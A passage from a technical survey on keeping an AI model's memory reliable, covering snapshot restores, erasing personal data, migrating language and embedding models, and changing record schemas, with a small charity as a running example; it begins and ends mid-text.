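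Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, went further and saved the whole memory after every write. They then tested whether an assistant could answer questions as though later conversations had never happened. With Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a snapshot scored 36.1%, against 28.9% for searching the history without restoring anything. They didn't compare it with restoring single records. Users could also describe the version they wanted in words, but on the same set of conversations the system's first choice was right only 20.5% of the time. Staff should therefore choose a snapshot by its date and contents. ChronoMem updates any outside search index only after it has restored the records, and doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed, so the mismatch described above could still occur.

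A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP02 Architect fault-tolerant memory stores with redundancy and failover* recommends writing down what should happen when a memory store fails, then causing such failures on a regular schedule in a test system and comparing the results. It is mainly about switching to a standby store, but the method also suits restoring a snapshot. A quarterly drill for the charity could go like this:

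1. Restore a snapshot to a separate test system with email, payments and scheduled jobs switched off. Otherwise the copy might send the monthly report a second time.
2. Compare the records with the manifest to find any that are missing or changed.
3. Ask questions with known answers, such as when the grant application is due and which colleague has an allergy.
4. Ask the assistant to write to a donor, and check that it asks for approval first.
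5. Record how long the restore took and what failed.

Islam and colleagues did something similar in their simulation. They saved and reloaded five memory systems after every checkpoint, and all 1,379 test questions received the same evidence and verdict as in a run without restarts. This shows that an exact restore is possible under clean conditions. They didn't test a crash during a save, which can leave a half-written file. The usual precaution is to write the snapshot under a temporary name and rename it once it is complete.

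### Version history in current products

Commercial services already offer parts of this. Anthropic's and Google's are tools for developers, while ChatGPT's is for users.

| | Anthropic's agent memory | Google's Memory Bank | ChatGPT's saved memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | A version for every change | A revision for every change, unless switched off | On some plans and platforms |
| Kept for | 30 days, with recent versions kept longer | 365 days by default | Not specified |
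| Going back | Copy the old text into the current memory | A rollback command for each memory | Depends on the plan and platform |
| Export | Through the developer interface | Developers can list revisions with Google's software kit | Users can copy the text by hand |

Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that each version records whether the memory was created, changed or deleted, and which user, program or session did it. If an assistant made the change, the entry names the session, and the developer has to look that session up for more detail. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* explains that when a model updates a memory, the revision also contains what the model extracted from the new material before merging it with the old text. A developer can then tell whether the extraction or the merge caused an error. Developers can also label revisions with the source of the data.

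Retention periods can be too short for a deleted memory to be recovered. Google keeps revisions for a year by default, but only for 48 hours after a memory is deleted. Its software can delete a memory automatically when new information seems to contradict it. If that happens on a Friday evening, the recovery period ends before staff return on Monday. Anthropic keeps the versions of a deleted memory but may remove older ones after 30 days, and it advises developers to export them if they need a longer history.

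Both developer services restore one memory at a time. To return a whole store to its state on a given day, staff would have to find that day's version of every memory, so they still need their own snapshots.

### When a user wants something erased

The history and copies that make memory recoverable also make it harder to erase. Suppose the colleague with the peanut allergy leaves the charity and asks it to delete her medical information. If staff delete only the current record, the allergy remains in the original conversation, in older versions of the record, in any notes that mention it, and in the snapshots. The next time the writer rebuilds the notes from the raw history, it will create the record again. Restoring last week's snapshot would also bring it back.

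*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats every summary, embedding and cached answer made from a deleted message as suspect. The source links in each record show which items came from that message.

Islam and colleagues tested deletion requests that described a fact without identifying the messages that contained it. Mem0 repeated the deleted value to the user in 17 test questions because its ordinary update step had kept it. With the full history in its context window, the model received the deleted value in 46 questions and repeated it in 4. LEDGER never passed on a deleted value, even when it could search the original messages. The other systems could delete only by message number in this test, so the comparison partly reflects how the researchers connected them.

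LEDGER deletes a fact with all its versions, then removes every message that supported it or mentions the erased value. It also removes some messages that only name the subject, which may destroy harmless details, but the researchers didn't measure how much is lost. A message containing the fact can still survive if the model never extracted the fact from it and the message names neither the subject nor an erased value. LEDGER also can't erase the fact from earlier snapshots, cached answers or logs.

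To close those gaps, the charity could handle the request in this way:

1. Use the source links and a text search to find the messages, versions and notes that contain the allergy.
2. Delete them, then rebuild the affected notes and the index from what remains.
3. Add a tombstone, a marker that something has been deleted, to a list stored outside the snapshots. It should contain a meaningless identifier and the date, because a name like "peanut-allergy" would reveal what the charity had erased.
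4. Delete old snapshots on a fixed schedule, and tell the colleague when the last one containing her information will expire.
5. After any restore, apply the list of deletions before the assistant starts work.

Under this arrangement, the writer can only add to the raw history, while a separate deletion process can remove material from it. Anthropic's service similarly lets a developer blank out the text of an old version but keep the entry showing who made the change and when. The developer can't blank out the current version without first replacing or deleting the memory.

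The expiry date matters because few systems erase everything at once. OpenAI, for example, may keep logs of deleted ChatGPT memories for up to 30 days. If the charity keeps monthly snapshots for a year, the allergy record could remain in a backup for that long. The charity could shorten that period, or encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in old snapshots. But it erases everything stored under that key, so it suits a departing colleague better than someone who wants to remove a single fact.

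The restore drill can also test the deletions. Staff restore a snapshot taken before the colleague's request, apply the list of deletions, and ask the assistant whether anyone in the office has an allergy.

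## Replacing the model or the embedding model

Versions, checksums and snapshots protect records from accidental changes, but an assistant can also start answering worse from unchanged records after someone replaces the software that writes, searches or reads them. Operators change models to save money, to get better answers, or sometimes because a provider withdraws the old one. Google Cloud's *model versions*, for example, lists retirement dates for its embedding models. Operators usually leave the memory store unchanged when they switch models.

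### Two models and two sets of notes

Goyal and Ray tested what a new model can do with a store that another model built. They scripted 48 histories and wrote 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, changes over time, contradictions, chains of several facts, and things with more than one name. The answers are random codes, so a model can't know them from training and a program can score them exactly. They kept each history in the four formats described earlier: raw history, RAG passages, notes and structured records. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each wrote their own notes and structured records, then answered questions using their own set and the other model's.

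Before collecting the main results, they committed to four predictions and set a threshold of five percentage points for each. They also chose a comparison that keeps the reader the same. A new model first answers from the store it inherited and then from a store it built itself, so a difference in score can't come from one model simply being cleverer than the other. They express the result as retained performance:

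retained performance = (score on inherited memory − chance) / (score on own memory − chance)

Chance is the score that guessing would earn. It is practically zero here, so the measure reduces to one score divided by the other. A value of 1 means the new model loses nothing by inheriting the old store. The scores for notes were:

| Reader | With Llama's notes | With Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
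| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Qwen scores 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, so it keeps about 72% of its performance. Llama scores 0.475 with Qwen's notes and 0.376 with its own, an improvement of about 26%.

An operator who moves from Llama to Qwen gives up more than a quarter of what Qwen could do (a ratio of 0.72), while a move from Qwen to Llama brings a gain (1.26). Goyal and Ray had predicted that notes would lose performance on average over both directions, but the gain cancelled the loss and the average was 0.99. An operator migrates in only one direction, so they need the figure for that direction rather than the average.

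Both models scored about 47% with Qwen's notes and between 34% and 38% with Llama's, so in this test, which model wrote the notes mattered much more than which model read them. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up more space.

An operator could easily miss this problem, because replacing Llama with Qwen while keeping Llama's notes lowers accuracy only slightly, from 37.6% to 33.9%. Qwen is the stronger model when given the full raw history, answering 91% of the questions correctly compared with 71% for Llama. It does slightly worse than Llama with Llama's notes because they lack the facts it needs.

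When Llama replaces Qwen instead, accuracy stays at about 47% if Llama inherits Qwen's notes and falls to 37.6% if it writes new ones. Rebuilding notes after every change of model is therefore a bad rule. It helps only if the new model writes better notes than the old one did.

Swapping structured records between the models hardly changed their scores. Llama scored 84.6% with its own records and 84.5% with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 98.8% with either. With a fixed schema, a model only fills in values, and the two models did so almost identically. But the researchers designed the schema around the events in their own scripts, and the assistant used a different method to read these records than to read notes.

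### Missing facts or unfamiliar wording

A new model might do badly with old notes because they lack facts or because it responds differently to the way they are written. There is some evidence for both. In a pilot study for *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the same material to between two and seven models and found that their outputs diverged more as they added models. Part of that increase may be due to group size, since a larger group is more likely to contain a disagreement. They also worded the same memory in several ways and found that different reader models gave different answers when given these versions.

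Wording was not the main problem in the portability experiment, however. Goyal and Ray had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen did the rewriting and by 4.2 when Llama did. Llama reached only 42% of the notes it was supposed to rewrite, and it dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. Asking a new model to rewrite old notes can therefore lose more facts without recovering any.

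The two models are small and old by late 2026, so larger ones might inherit memory more successfully. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, exchanged memories between three larger models working on coding tasks. These are the average success rates over three coding tests:

| Model doing the work | No memory | Another model's memory | Its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
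| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

On average, models always did better with inherited memory than with none, and as well or better with their own. The differences are small, and some may be noise. The memories were also general lessons, such as testing a fix before submitting it, which a model can use in almost any wording, unlike a payment address, which is useless if one digit is wrong. *MemCollab* (2026), however, reports that plain transfer between models could lower performance in mathematics and coding. It attributes this to memories that mix reusable knowledge with the habits of the model that produced them.

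Real histories also differ from the scripted ones, which had objective answers and fitted into both models' context windows. Years of conversation at a charity would be longer and vaguer, so the model writing the notes would have to leave more out. The 0.72 and 1.26 therefore describe one pair of models on one kind of material. Testing each direction separately makes sense more widely, because two models rarely write equally good notes.

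### Where the answers were lost

When an assistant gives a wrong answer after an upgrade, the new model is the obvious suspect. To find the actual cause, Goyal and Ray asked the questions under three conditions: normally, with the correct stored items placed in front of the reader, and with the original event placed there. They then split the errors by subtraction:

retrieval loss = score with the correct stored items − normal score

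writing loss = score with the original event − score with the correct stored items

reading loss = 1 − score with the original event

These losses add up to the difference between the normal score and a perfect one.

| Stage | Points lost with notes | Points lost with RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 46.7 (80%) | 0.5 (1%) |
| Retrieval | 3.6 (6%) | 36.4 (81%) |
| Reading | 8.1 (14%) | 8.1 (18%) |
| Total | 58.4 | 45.0 |

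When an answer from notes was wrong, the writer had usually left the fact out, whereas with RAG the passage was nearly always intact but the search had failed to return it. Given the right passages, both models answered 88–95% of questions correctly, up from 53–56%. The search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time, but it was deliberately basic, with no keyword matching or second ranking step, and a better one would miss less.

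Some of the reading loss comes from hard questions, so even 8.1 points may overstate the reader's share. If the charity's assistant forgets the peanut allergy after an upgrade, staff should first check whether the notes contain it, then whether the search returns it. They also need to know how the old system answered, because most of these losses existed before anyone changed a model.

### Why old and new embeddings do not mix

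An embedding has meaning only in relation to other embeddings from the same model. Suppose embeddings had just two numbers. The old model gives the donor rule (1, 0) and the supplier's address (0, 1). The new model gives the donor rule (0, 1) and the address (−1, 0). The software compares two embeddings by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, so a perfect match scores 1.

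The director asks whether the assistant may write to Mrs Hall, and the new model embeds the question as (0, 1). Its score against the new embedding of the donor rule is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, the correct result. But in an index built with the old model, the donor rule scores 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 and the supplier's address scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The search therefore returns the address with a perfect score and no error.

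Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and models differ in more complicated ways, but the same thing happens. Two of Google's embedding models both produce 3,072 numbers by default, but Google's *Embeddings* warns that the two are incompatible and that developers must re-embed all their data when they switch. Changing the model's name in a script isn't enough, because the older model returns one embedding for each text in a list, while the newer one may combine several texts into a single embedding. A script that sends records in groups could therefore get one embedding for the whole group.

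Goyal and Ray measured the cost of stopping halfway. They upgraded the embedding model bge-large-en from version 1.0 to version 1.5 and compared three indexes:

| Index | Searches that found the evidence | Correct answers | Gain over the old index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old embeddings only | 48.5% | 42.6% | – |
| Half old, half new | 52.1% | 47.5% | 4.96 points |
| New embeddings only | 60.0% | 54.5% | 11.90 points |

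The half-migrated index missed almost 60% of the possible gain, which confirmed one of the predictions, but it still did better than the old index. An operator who compares only the scores before and after the change would see an improvement and might conclude that the migration had finished.

The experiment covers only one upgrade, between two closely related models. The similarity between the two versions' embeddings was 0.904 (1 means identical). Less closely related models would probably mix worse. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) searched an old model's index with a new model's question embeddings and found between 59% and 72% of what a full re-embedding would have found. When the old embeddings came from GloVe, a much simpler method, the figure was 21%.

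Some embedding models are designed to share a vector space. Voyage AI's *Text Embeddings* lists a series of models whose embeddings are all compatible with one another, and Voyage AI's *voyage-4-nano* states that switching within the series requires no new index. This guarantee covers specific models, and similar names or embeddings of equal length do not show that other models are compatible.

### Ways to change the embedding model

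The usual method is a full rebuild. The software embeds every record with the new model and builds a second index while the old model and index continue to handle queries. Staff test the new index, switch to it, and later delete the old one. Many databases also need a new graph of links between neighbouring embeddings, which speeds up searching. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* treats building this graph as a separate stage.

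A rebuild needs storage for two indexes and brings no benefit until the switch. On a very large collection it can take days, so researchers have looked for ways to use the new model sooner. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on 16 pairs of embedding models, mostly with a collection of a million web passages. Their main point is that the methods only postpone the work of embedding every document with the new model, which the operator must still finish before deleting the old index.

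**Searching two indexes.** The software can keep old and new embeddings apart, search each index with its own model, and combine the results. Combining them is hard because the two models may score on different scales. Byun, Chang and Moon (2026), in *PoTAS*, moved a collection of photographs and captions to a new model that gave higher scores than the old one on every query. Merging by score returned only items that had already moved, so with a tenth of the collection moved, searches would miss the other nine tenths. Results fell below those of the old model as soon as the migration began.

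The merge worked well when the two models' scores had similar scales. When they didn't, Byun and colleagues adjusted the new scores to match the old ones by comparing the best results from each index. On average, this beat the old model from the start of the migration. They tested images and scanned documents, so a memory store would need its own test.

**Translating the questions.** An adapter is a small program that converts the new model's embedding of a question into the one the old model would have produced, so that the old index remains usable. Vejendla trained adapters on 20,000 documents embedded by both models, out of a million. The training minimises the average squared distance between the translated embedding and the old one:

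loss = average of ‖g(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

Here g is the adapter. The simplest version only rotates the embeddings, and the most complex is a small neural network. On text, the adapters recovered between 95% and 99% of the results of a full re-embedding, but at most 72% when the old embeddings came from GloVe.

The most useful comparison, which these figures leave out, is between using an adapter and keeping the old model with the old index. An adapter is worth using only if it does better. In one upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested, the old model put 83.4% of the relevant passages among its first ten results and the new one put 88.1%. An adapter would need to reach 94.7% of the new model's score to match the old model, and the best of five types reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model on only one, by less than half a percentage point.

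Part of this disagreement comes from differences in the tests. Vejendla used news articles and similar texts as queries and counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it. Zhao and colleagues used mostly real search questions and passages that people had judged relevant, which is closer to how someone uses an assistant's memory.

The savings are also uncertain. Vejendla estimates in one place that re-embedding a million items takes about 100 hours on a graphics processor, and in another that it takes an hour or less. If the lower estimate is right, there is little to save at that size.

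**Re-ranking the old results.** The software can also take the best 25 or 50 candidates from the old index, embed them with the new model, and rank them again. It keeps the new embeddings, so the migration advances as people ask questions. In the same upgrade, re-ranking 50 candidates came within 0.23 percentage points of the new model's results. By then the software had embedded 26% of the collection, while a background rebuild had embedded 3% and was still giving the old model's results.

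The drawback is a delay while the software embeds candidates, which took between 31 and 187 milliseconds for 50 documents on an idle processor and longer when other work was waiting. The postponed work also arrives quickly in a small store. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on average, the share of documents embedded after m questions is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

where K is the number of candidates per question and N is the number of documents. If the charity has 2,000 records and the software re-ranks 25 for each question, the limit after 200 questions is already 92%. Real questions overlap, so the true share would be lower, but there is little left to postpone.

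| Method | What answers questions during the migration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full rebuild | The old model with the old index | No benefit until the switch |
| Two indexes | Each model with its own index | Scores may not be comparable |
| Adapter | The new model, translated for the old index | Usually worse than the old model |
| Re-ranking | The old index, with the new model ranking its results | Slower answers, and little to postpone in a small store |

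The charity should choose a full rebuild, because re-embedding one history cost about 1.3 cents in the portability experiment. Staff should first check that the new model finds their own records better than the current one, because two of the supposed upgrades that Zhao and colleagues tested made practically no difference.

### Repairing inherited memory

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair stores after a change of model. They counted a repair as successful if the new model regained at least 90% of the score it would have had with a store of its own. The table gives the number of successes out of 48 histories.

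| Repair | Llama's store, now read by Qwen | Qwen's store, now read by Llama | Typical cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the notes from the notes alone | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rewrite the notes from the raw history | 34 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Re-embed the RAG passages | 48 | 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the structured records | 48 | 48 | Almost nothing |

Rewriting notes without the raw history never worked because the notes didn't contain the missing facts. Recovery was possible when Qwen did the repair with the raw history, and 22 of its 34 successes regained at least 99% of the target score. Averaged over both directions, repairs from the raw history scored 8.9 points higher than repairs from the notes alone, which confirmed another prediction.

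Llama failed every time because it reached its output length limit before finishing the notes. It might have succeeded with a higher limit. Still, the experiment shows that keeping the raw history is not enough unless the operator has also tested the model that will do the repair.

The failures in that direction conflict with the earlier scores, in which Llama did better with Qwen's unrepaired notes than with its own. Rewriting Qwen's notes probably made them worse, though the repair test had its own budgets and baseline.

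Re-embedding passages and rebuilding structured records succeeded because both mostly repeat a mechanical step on text or fields that still exist. The costs are for short scripted histories and would be higher for a larger store.

### What 20 questions can show

Running all 160 questions for every possible change takes time, so Goyal and Ray checked how well 20 of them predicted the score on the other 140. The short test ranked systems fairly well. Its predictions were off by an average of about 10 percentage points for a previously unseen pair of models and 12 for a new memory format. For the new format, they were also too high by 3.1 points on average.

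An error of that size is about what chance would produce. For n independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error, a measure of how far a score typically strays, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 questions and 4 with 160. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The half-migrated index scored 7 points lower than a full re-embedding, a gap smaller than the typical error of the 20-question test. Even the 13-point drop when Qwen used Llama's notes is only slightly larger than that error. The test can therefore catch a migration that has gone badly wrong, but a good result isn't enough to justify approving one.

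The charity's short check should include questions about the allergy, the donor rule and the supplier's address. The charity should treat a new mistake on any of these as a reason to stop, whatever the total score. One wrong answer out of 20 changes the score by only five points, but it could lead to a payment going to the wrong account.

### A migration in order

The following procedure covers replacing the writer, reader or embedding model. Changes to the fields of stored records need further steps, which the next section describes.

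1. Choose one component to replace, and take a snapshot of the records, the index and the settings. If staff replace two at once, they won't know which one caused a problem. Stop if the snapshot doesn't restore properly in a test system.
2. Write test questions from the charity's own records and save the current system's answers. Set the largest acceptable loss now, before anyone has seen the new results. Stop if the current system already gets a critical question wrong, and repair that first.
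3. Confirm that each service is running the intended model, with the expected context window and embedding length. For a new embedding model, embed a few records with both versions and compare them. Stop if the results are practically identical, because the old model may still be running under the new name.
4. For a new reader or writer, make a copy of the store and have the new writer produce fresh notes there from the raw history. Test the reader that will be in use with both the inherited notes and the fresh ones, and keep the better set. Stop if neither does as well as the current system.
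5. For a new embedding model, build a separate index from every record while the old model and index continue to answer. Add each new record to both indexes. Stop if the number of embeddings differs from the number of items that should have one, or if the new index finds fewer of the test records than the old one.
6. Run the 20-question check. Stop if the score falls sharply or the assistant gets a critical question wrong.
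7. Run the full set of questions, with separate scores for notes, passages and structured records, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Repeat the run if the models' answers vary. Stop if the loss exceeds the limit from step 2.
8. Switch the embedding model and the index in a single step, so that no question from the new model reaches the old index. Switch back if a critical question fails in the live system.
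9. Keep the old model and index for a fixed period and continue adding new records to both indexes. Otherwise, switching back would lose everything the assistant had learned since the change. Delete the old index when the period ends, provided that the provider's retirement date doesn't come first.

Suppose the charity is changing its embedding model. The current system answers 16 of the 20 questions correctly and the new one answers 15, a difference well within the test's margin of error. But the new mistake is about which colleague has an allergy, so staff pause the change. The record's text is intact and the old index still returns it, so the fault is in the new index. Staff keep using the old model and index while they look for the cause.

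## Changing the format of stored records

In the portability experiment, the two models could use each other's structured records with almost no loss, but both used the same schema. When the schema changes, software can overlook or misread old records even though the text and the models stay the same. This may produce an error, an empty search result or a plausible but wrong answer.

### What different changes do

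Suppose a developer updates the software behind the charity's assistant and doesn't convert the old records.

| Change | Example | Result for an old record |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed field or label | "Rule" becomes "instruction" | Usually nothing: a filter for the new name doesn't match it |
| New field with a default | Records now expire after 90 days unless someone sets another period | Something wrong: the donor rule of 12 January lapses in April |
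| New date format | The software now reads the month before the day | An error for 14/03, but 03/04 changes from 3 April to 4 March |
| Merged categories | "Allergy" and "food preference" become "diet" | Something wrong: a dangerous allergy looks like a dislike |
| Free-text field name | One writer uses "payment address" and another "bank details" | Nothing, or only some of the records |

The date change causes some failures that raise errors and some that don't. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 have a day above 12 and can't be read with the month first. Another 12, such as 5 May, are the same either way. The remaining 132 turn into a different valid date. A developer who repairs only the records that raise errors will leave these wrong dates in place.

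A change in scoring can go unnoticed just as easily. After one revision of its search method, the memory system Mem0 still returned relevance scores between 0 and 1, but the same match could get a different score. Its documentation tells developers to retune any fixed cut-off. An application that kept its old cut-off would retrieve a different selection of memories without getting an error.

Stricter software turns some of these changes into errors. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) describes data pipelines, in which each program passes a table to the next. The paper explains that a later step fails if it needs a column that someone has dropped, or if it tries to match numbers with a column that now contains words. But if a step uses the wrong one of two similarly named columns, the result can look correct. Many memory stores are looser than these tables because each record can have its own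 fields. A filter skips any record that lacks the field it checks, without raising an error.

Free-text field names vary even without an update, because models choose different words. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, gave three models ten facts in separate requests and asked for each fact as an entity, a field name and a value. They expected "birth_place" for a place of birth, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "was_born_in", GPT-5.2 wrote "place_of_birth" and GPT-4o-mini wrote "born_in". Claude used the expected names for 70% of the facts, GPT-5.2 for 60% and GPT-4o-mini for 50%. A search by expected name would miss the rest, and the user would think the assistant had forgotten them.

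Ten facts is a very small sample, and the prompt didn't tell the models which names to use. The test also counts a model as wrong if it always writes "was_born_in", even though its records would match one another. A fixed list of names prevents most naming mismatches. As Zahn and colleagues point out, though, someone has to draw up the list in advance, and an assistant that encounters a new kind of fact may have to invent a name.

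### How 30 rules can disappear

Suppose the charity's memory store holds 200 records, of which 30 are standing instructions labeled "type: rule". The software loads all 30 at the start of each session. After an update, it searches for "kind: instruction" instead. No record has that label, so the search returns an empty list without an error. The assistant behaves as though the director had never set a rule, and writes to donors without asking.

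Anyone who opens the store can still read every rule, so the usual checks for loss and corruption find nothing wrong.

| Check | Before the update | After the update | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of records | 200 | 200 | No |
| Checksums | All match | All match | No |
| Number of standing instructions loaded | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| At least one instruction must load | Passes | Fails | Yes |
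| Test request to write to a donor, with email switched off | The assistant asks first | The assistant tries to send the letter | Yes |

The count has to come from the search that the assistant uses, because staff who count the records labelled "type: rule" directly in the database will get 30 both times.

Requiring a non-empty result is the easiest of these checks to automate, but the software needs a record that the user had rules before, since a new user has none. The check stops detecting the loss once the director sets one new rule. The software saves that rule in the new format, so the search returns one rule out of 31 and the check passes. Comparing the counts would still reveal the loss.

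Record counts can't detect a change that alters values without hiding records, as the new date format does. Staff can check for such changes with the known-answer questions from the restore drill, provided that at least one answer is a date like 3 April, which is valid in both formats.

### Documented cases in Mem0

Mem0's *Open Source*, a guide to upgrading the software, describes some changes that cause errors and others that can go unnoticed. An application that names the user in the old place in a search request now gets an error, so its developer will notice quickly. However, the default number of search results also fell from 100 to 20. If the charity's software asked for all 30 rules and relied on the default, at least ten would be missing, and the check for an empty result would not detect the problem.

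The same guide describes a naming mismatch between two versions of Mem0 written in different programming languages. One stores the text it uses for keyword search under "text_lemmatized" and the other under "textLemmatized". If programs in both languages share a collection of memories, this part of the keyword search doesn't work across them. The guide advises keeping separate collections.

Mem0's release notes also list repaired bugs, three of which bear directly on the example of the 30 rules:

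- Updating a memory could remove fields that the application had added. If the charity kept its "type: rule" label in such a field, correcting a spelling mistake in a rule could have removed the label.
- With one database, Turbopuffer, Mem0 ignored every filter condition except "at least" and "at most". A search for rules alone would have returned records of every type, so a check for an empty result would have missed the fault.
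- With another database, Milvus, updates failed in collections that lacked the fields for a particular kind of keyword search. The code for adding memories allowed for such collections, but the code for updating them didn't.

The release notes show that these bugs existed and that developers fixed them, but not how many memory stores the bugs damaged or what any assistant did as a result. There appears to be no published experiment that changes the schema of an assistant's own records and measures how its behavior changes. The loss in the example of the 30 rules follows from the way filters work, but nobody knows how often such losses happen.

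### Saved procedures for tools that have changed

Researchers have tested a related problem, in which a tool changes but the stored procedure describing it does not, as when the charity's calendar tool renamed its guest field. Du expects a growing share of saved procedures to become invalid where tools change quickly and memory systems don't track tool versions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the skills that assistants save for reuse, finds that detecting such changes in advance is "largely absent from current systems".

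The most informative experiment is in *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026), which used 180 tasks in GitLab, a web application for managing software projects. Assistants with three different memory systems built up memory on version 15 and then used it on version 18.9. The researchers compared these results with runs on version 18.9 in which the assistants started without memory from the old version.

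| Memory system | Tasks completed after a fresh start | Tasks completed with the old memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 88 | 62 |
| ReasoningBank | 90 | 70 |
| SKILL.nb | 110 | 111 |

When they started afresh, all three systems did better on the new version than on version 15, so the new version was not harder in itself. Judging from the logs, the old memories often referred to identifiers and page layouts that no longer existed. But part of the gap may have arisen because the researchers restored the old memory before every task. Those assistants couldn't retain anything they learned about the new version, whereas the ones that started afresh apparently could.

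SKILL.nb worked under the same restriction and lost nothing. It can store a step as code, as written instructions and as a statement of what the step is for. It checks the state of the page before and after each step. If the code no longer works, the assistant tries the written instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the purpose alone. If a calendar procedure includes "invite the guests", the assistant can still work from that phrase after the field name changes.

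An outdated procedure doesn't always do harm. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small model a shopping routine that added up the cheapest item in each category. The routine didn't suit some tasks, such as those with a discount on a more expensive pair. None of the 32 main runs, a quarter of which had no stored routine, showed the mistakes Cao predicted. But each prompt contained all the information the model needed, while an assistant on a changed website has to find it. The runs also covered only one model and short, invented tasks.

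A tool can also change its behavior while accepting the same request. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two versions of a GitHub tool that creates code repositories. If a request gives only a name, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. In one test, a model prepared requests for the newer version, and the researchers switched to the older version before the requests went through. Every delayed request that didn't specify private or public then asked for a public repository, without an error. Requests that explicitly asked for a private one kept that setting.

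Kim and Kang studied requests that waited a short time for execution. A procedure in a memory store may wait for months, so the tool it uses has more time to change. The procedure should therefore include every setting that matters, even when the current default is right. Comparing tool descriptions isn't enough to catch such changes, because Kim and Kang also found versions with the same relevant description but different behavior. A description may also be out of date. Chattopadhyay (2026) tests this case in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* by adding examples that still use old field names.

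*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that checking every version number and web address in a procedure raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. The paper's program, SkillGuard, first works out which details the procedure depends on. For instance, it ignores a version number in a comment but checks one in an instruction to install that version. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 harmless cases and, with the best model, found 76% of the known changes that broke a procedure.

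In that test, SkillGuard was given descriptions of the changes, which an operator often won't have. When it checked 49 real procedures against live sources, at least 86% of its reports were correct by the researchers' conservative count. The reports also helped a model repair procedures. It fixed 78% in one attempt when told which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when told only that the procedure was outdated. Success mostly meant that the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which doesn't prove that the procedure works.

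The charity can store the calendar procedure with the tool's version, the date of the last successful run and the purpose of each step. When the version changes, staff can run the procedure on a test calendar and check that the guests receive invitations. A reply of "meeting created" doesn't confirm this, since the tool may ignore a field it doesn't recognise. Assistants notice explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong results, so a tool that rejects unknown fields is safer.

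### A safe order for changing the schema

The charity can control changes to its own records more closely. The aim is to avoid any moment when the software depends on a field that some records don't have. Database engineers often call the method "expand and contract", because they add the new format before they remove the old one. For the 30 rules, it has six steps:

1. **Add the new field.** Add "kind" to the schema and leave "type" in place. Write down what each value means and what an empty field means.
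2. **Write both.** Save each new rule with both "type: rule" and "kind: instruction", while the software continues to read "type". Update the writer's prompt too, or the model may continue to produce only the old label.
3. **Convert the old records.** Take a snapshot, then fill in "kind" for all 200 records without changing "type" or the text.
4. **Compare.** Load the rules through each field and compare the two lists by identifier. Both should contain the same 30 rules, plus any new ones. Then run the test questions.
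5. **Switch reading.** Have the software read "kind", but continue to write both fields. Staff can then switch back without losing rules that the director has set in the meantime.
6. **Remove the old field.** Delete "type" only when no program, report or backup script still uses it.

The software has to start writing both fields before the conversion begins. Otherwise, a rule that the director sets during the conversion could be saved with only the old label and would disappear when the software switches to the new one.

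*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) recommends treating each schema change as a numbered migration that also covers the prompts, the checks on new records and the conversion of old ones. If the migration can't recover a value, it should mark that value as unknown. This is safer than filling in a default because staff can find the unknown values and ask about them. For example, if the charity adds an expiry field and the donor rule's expiry date is unknown, the rule should stay in force until the director answers.

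The written definitions in step 1 matter because two records can have the same fields and still require different actions. *Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to email a vendor after confirming approval. If the approval has since changed but the record has no date or status, the assistant can't tell that it changed. Shen argues that a schema should also specify which source prevails, how long a record remains valid and what happens when records conflict. The paper supports this with examples, not experiments.

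The comparison in step 4 shouldn't rely on a message that the conversion succeeded. According to its release notes, Mem0 used to report new memories as saved even when the database had rejected them. *MongoDB System Alert* (Clevyyy, 2026) warned that versions of a database migration tool before 1.16.0 could leave out documents, and could omit or misname fields when names conflicted. That tool moves ordinary business data, but the old copy of an assistant's memory should also be kept until someone has compared it with the new one.

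### When a model does the conversion

A simple script is enough to rename a label, and it treats every record the same way. A model is useful only when the new format requires judgment, such as separating allergies from food preferences after someone has merged them. The model may guess a missing value, drop a condition or use different labels for similar records. Small error rates also add up. If a model labels each rule correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 30 rules come out right is

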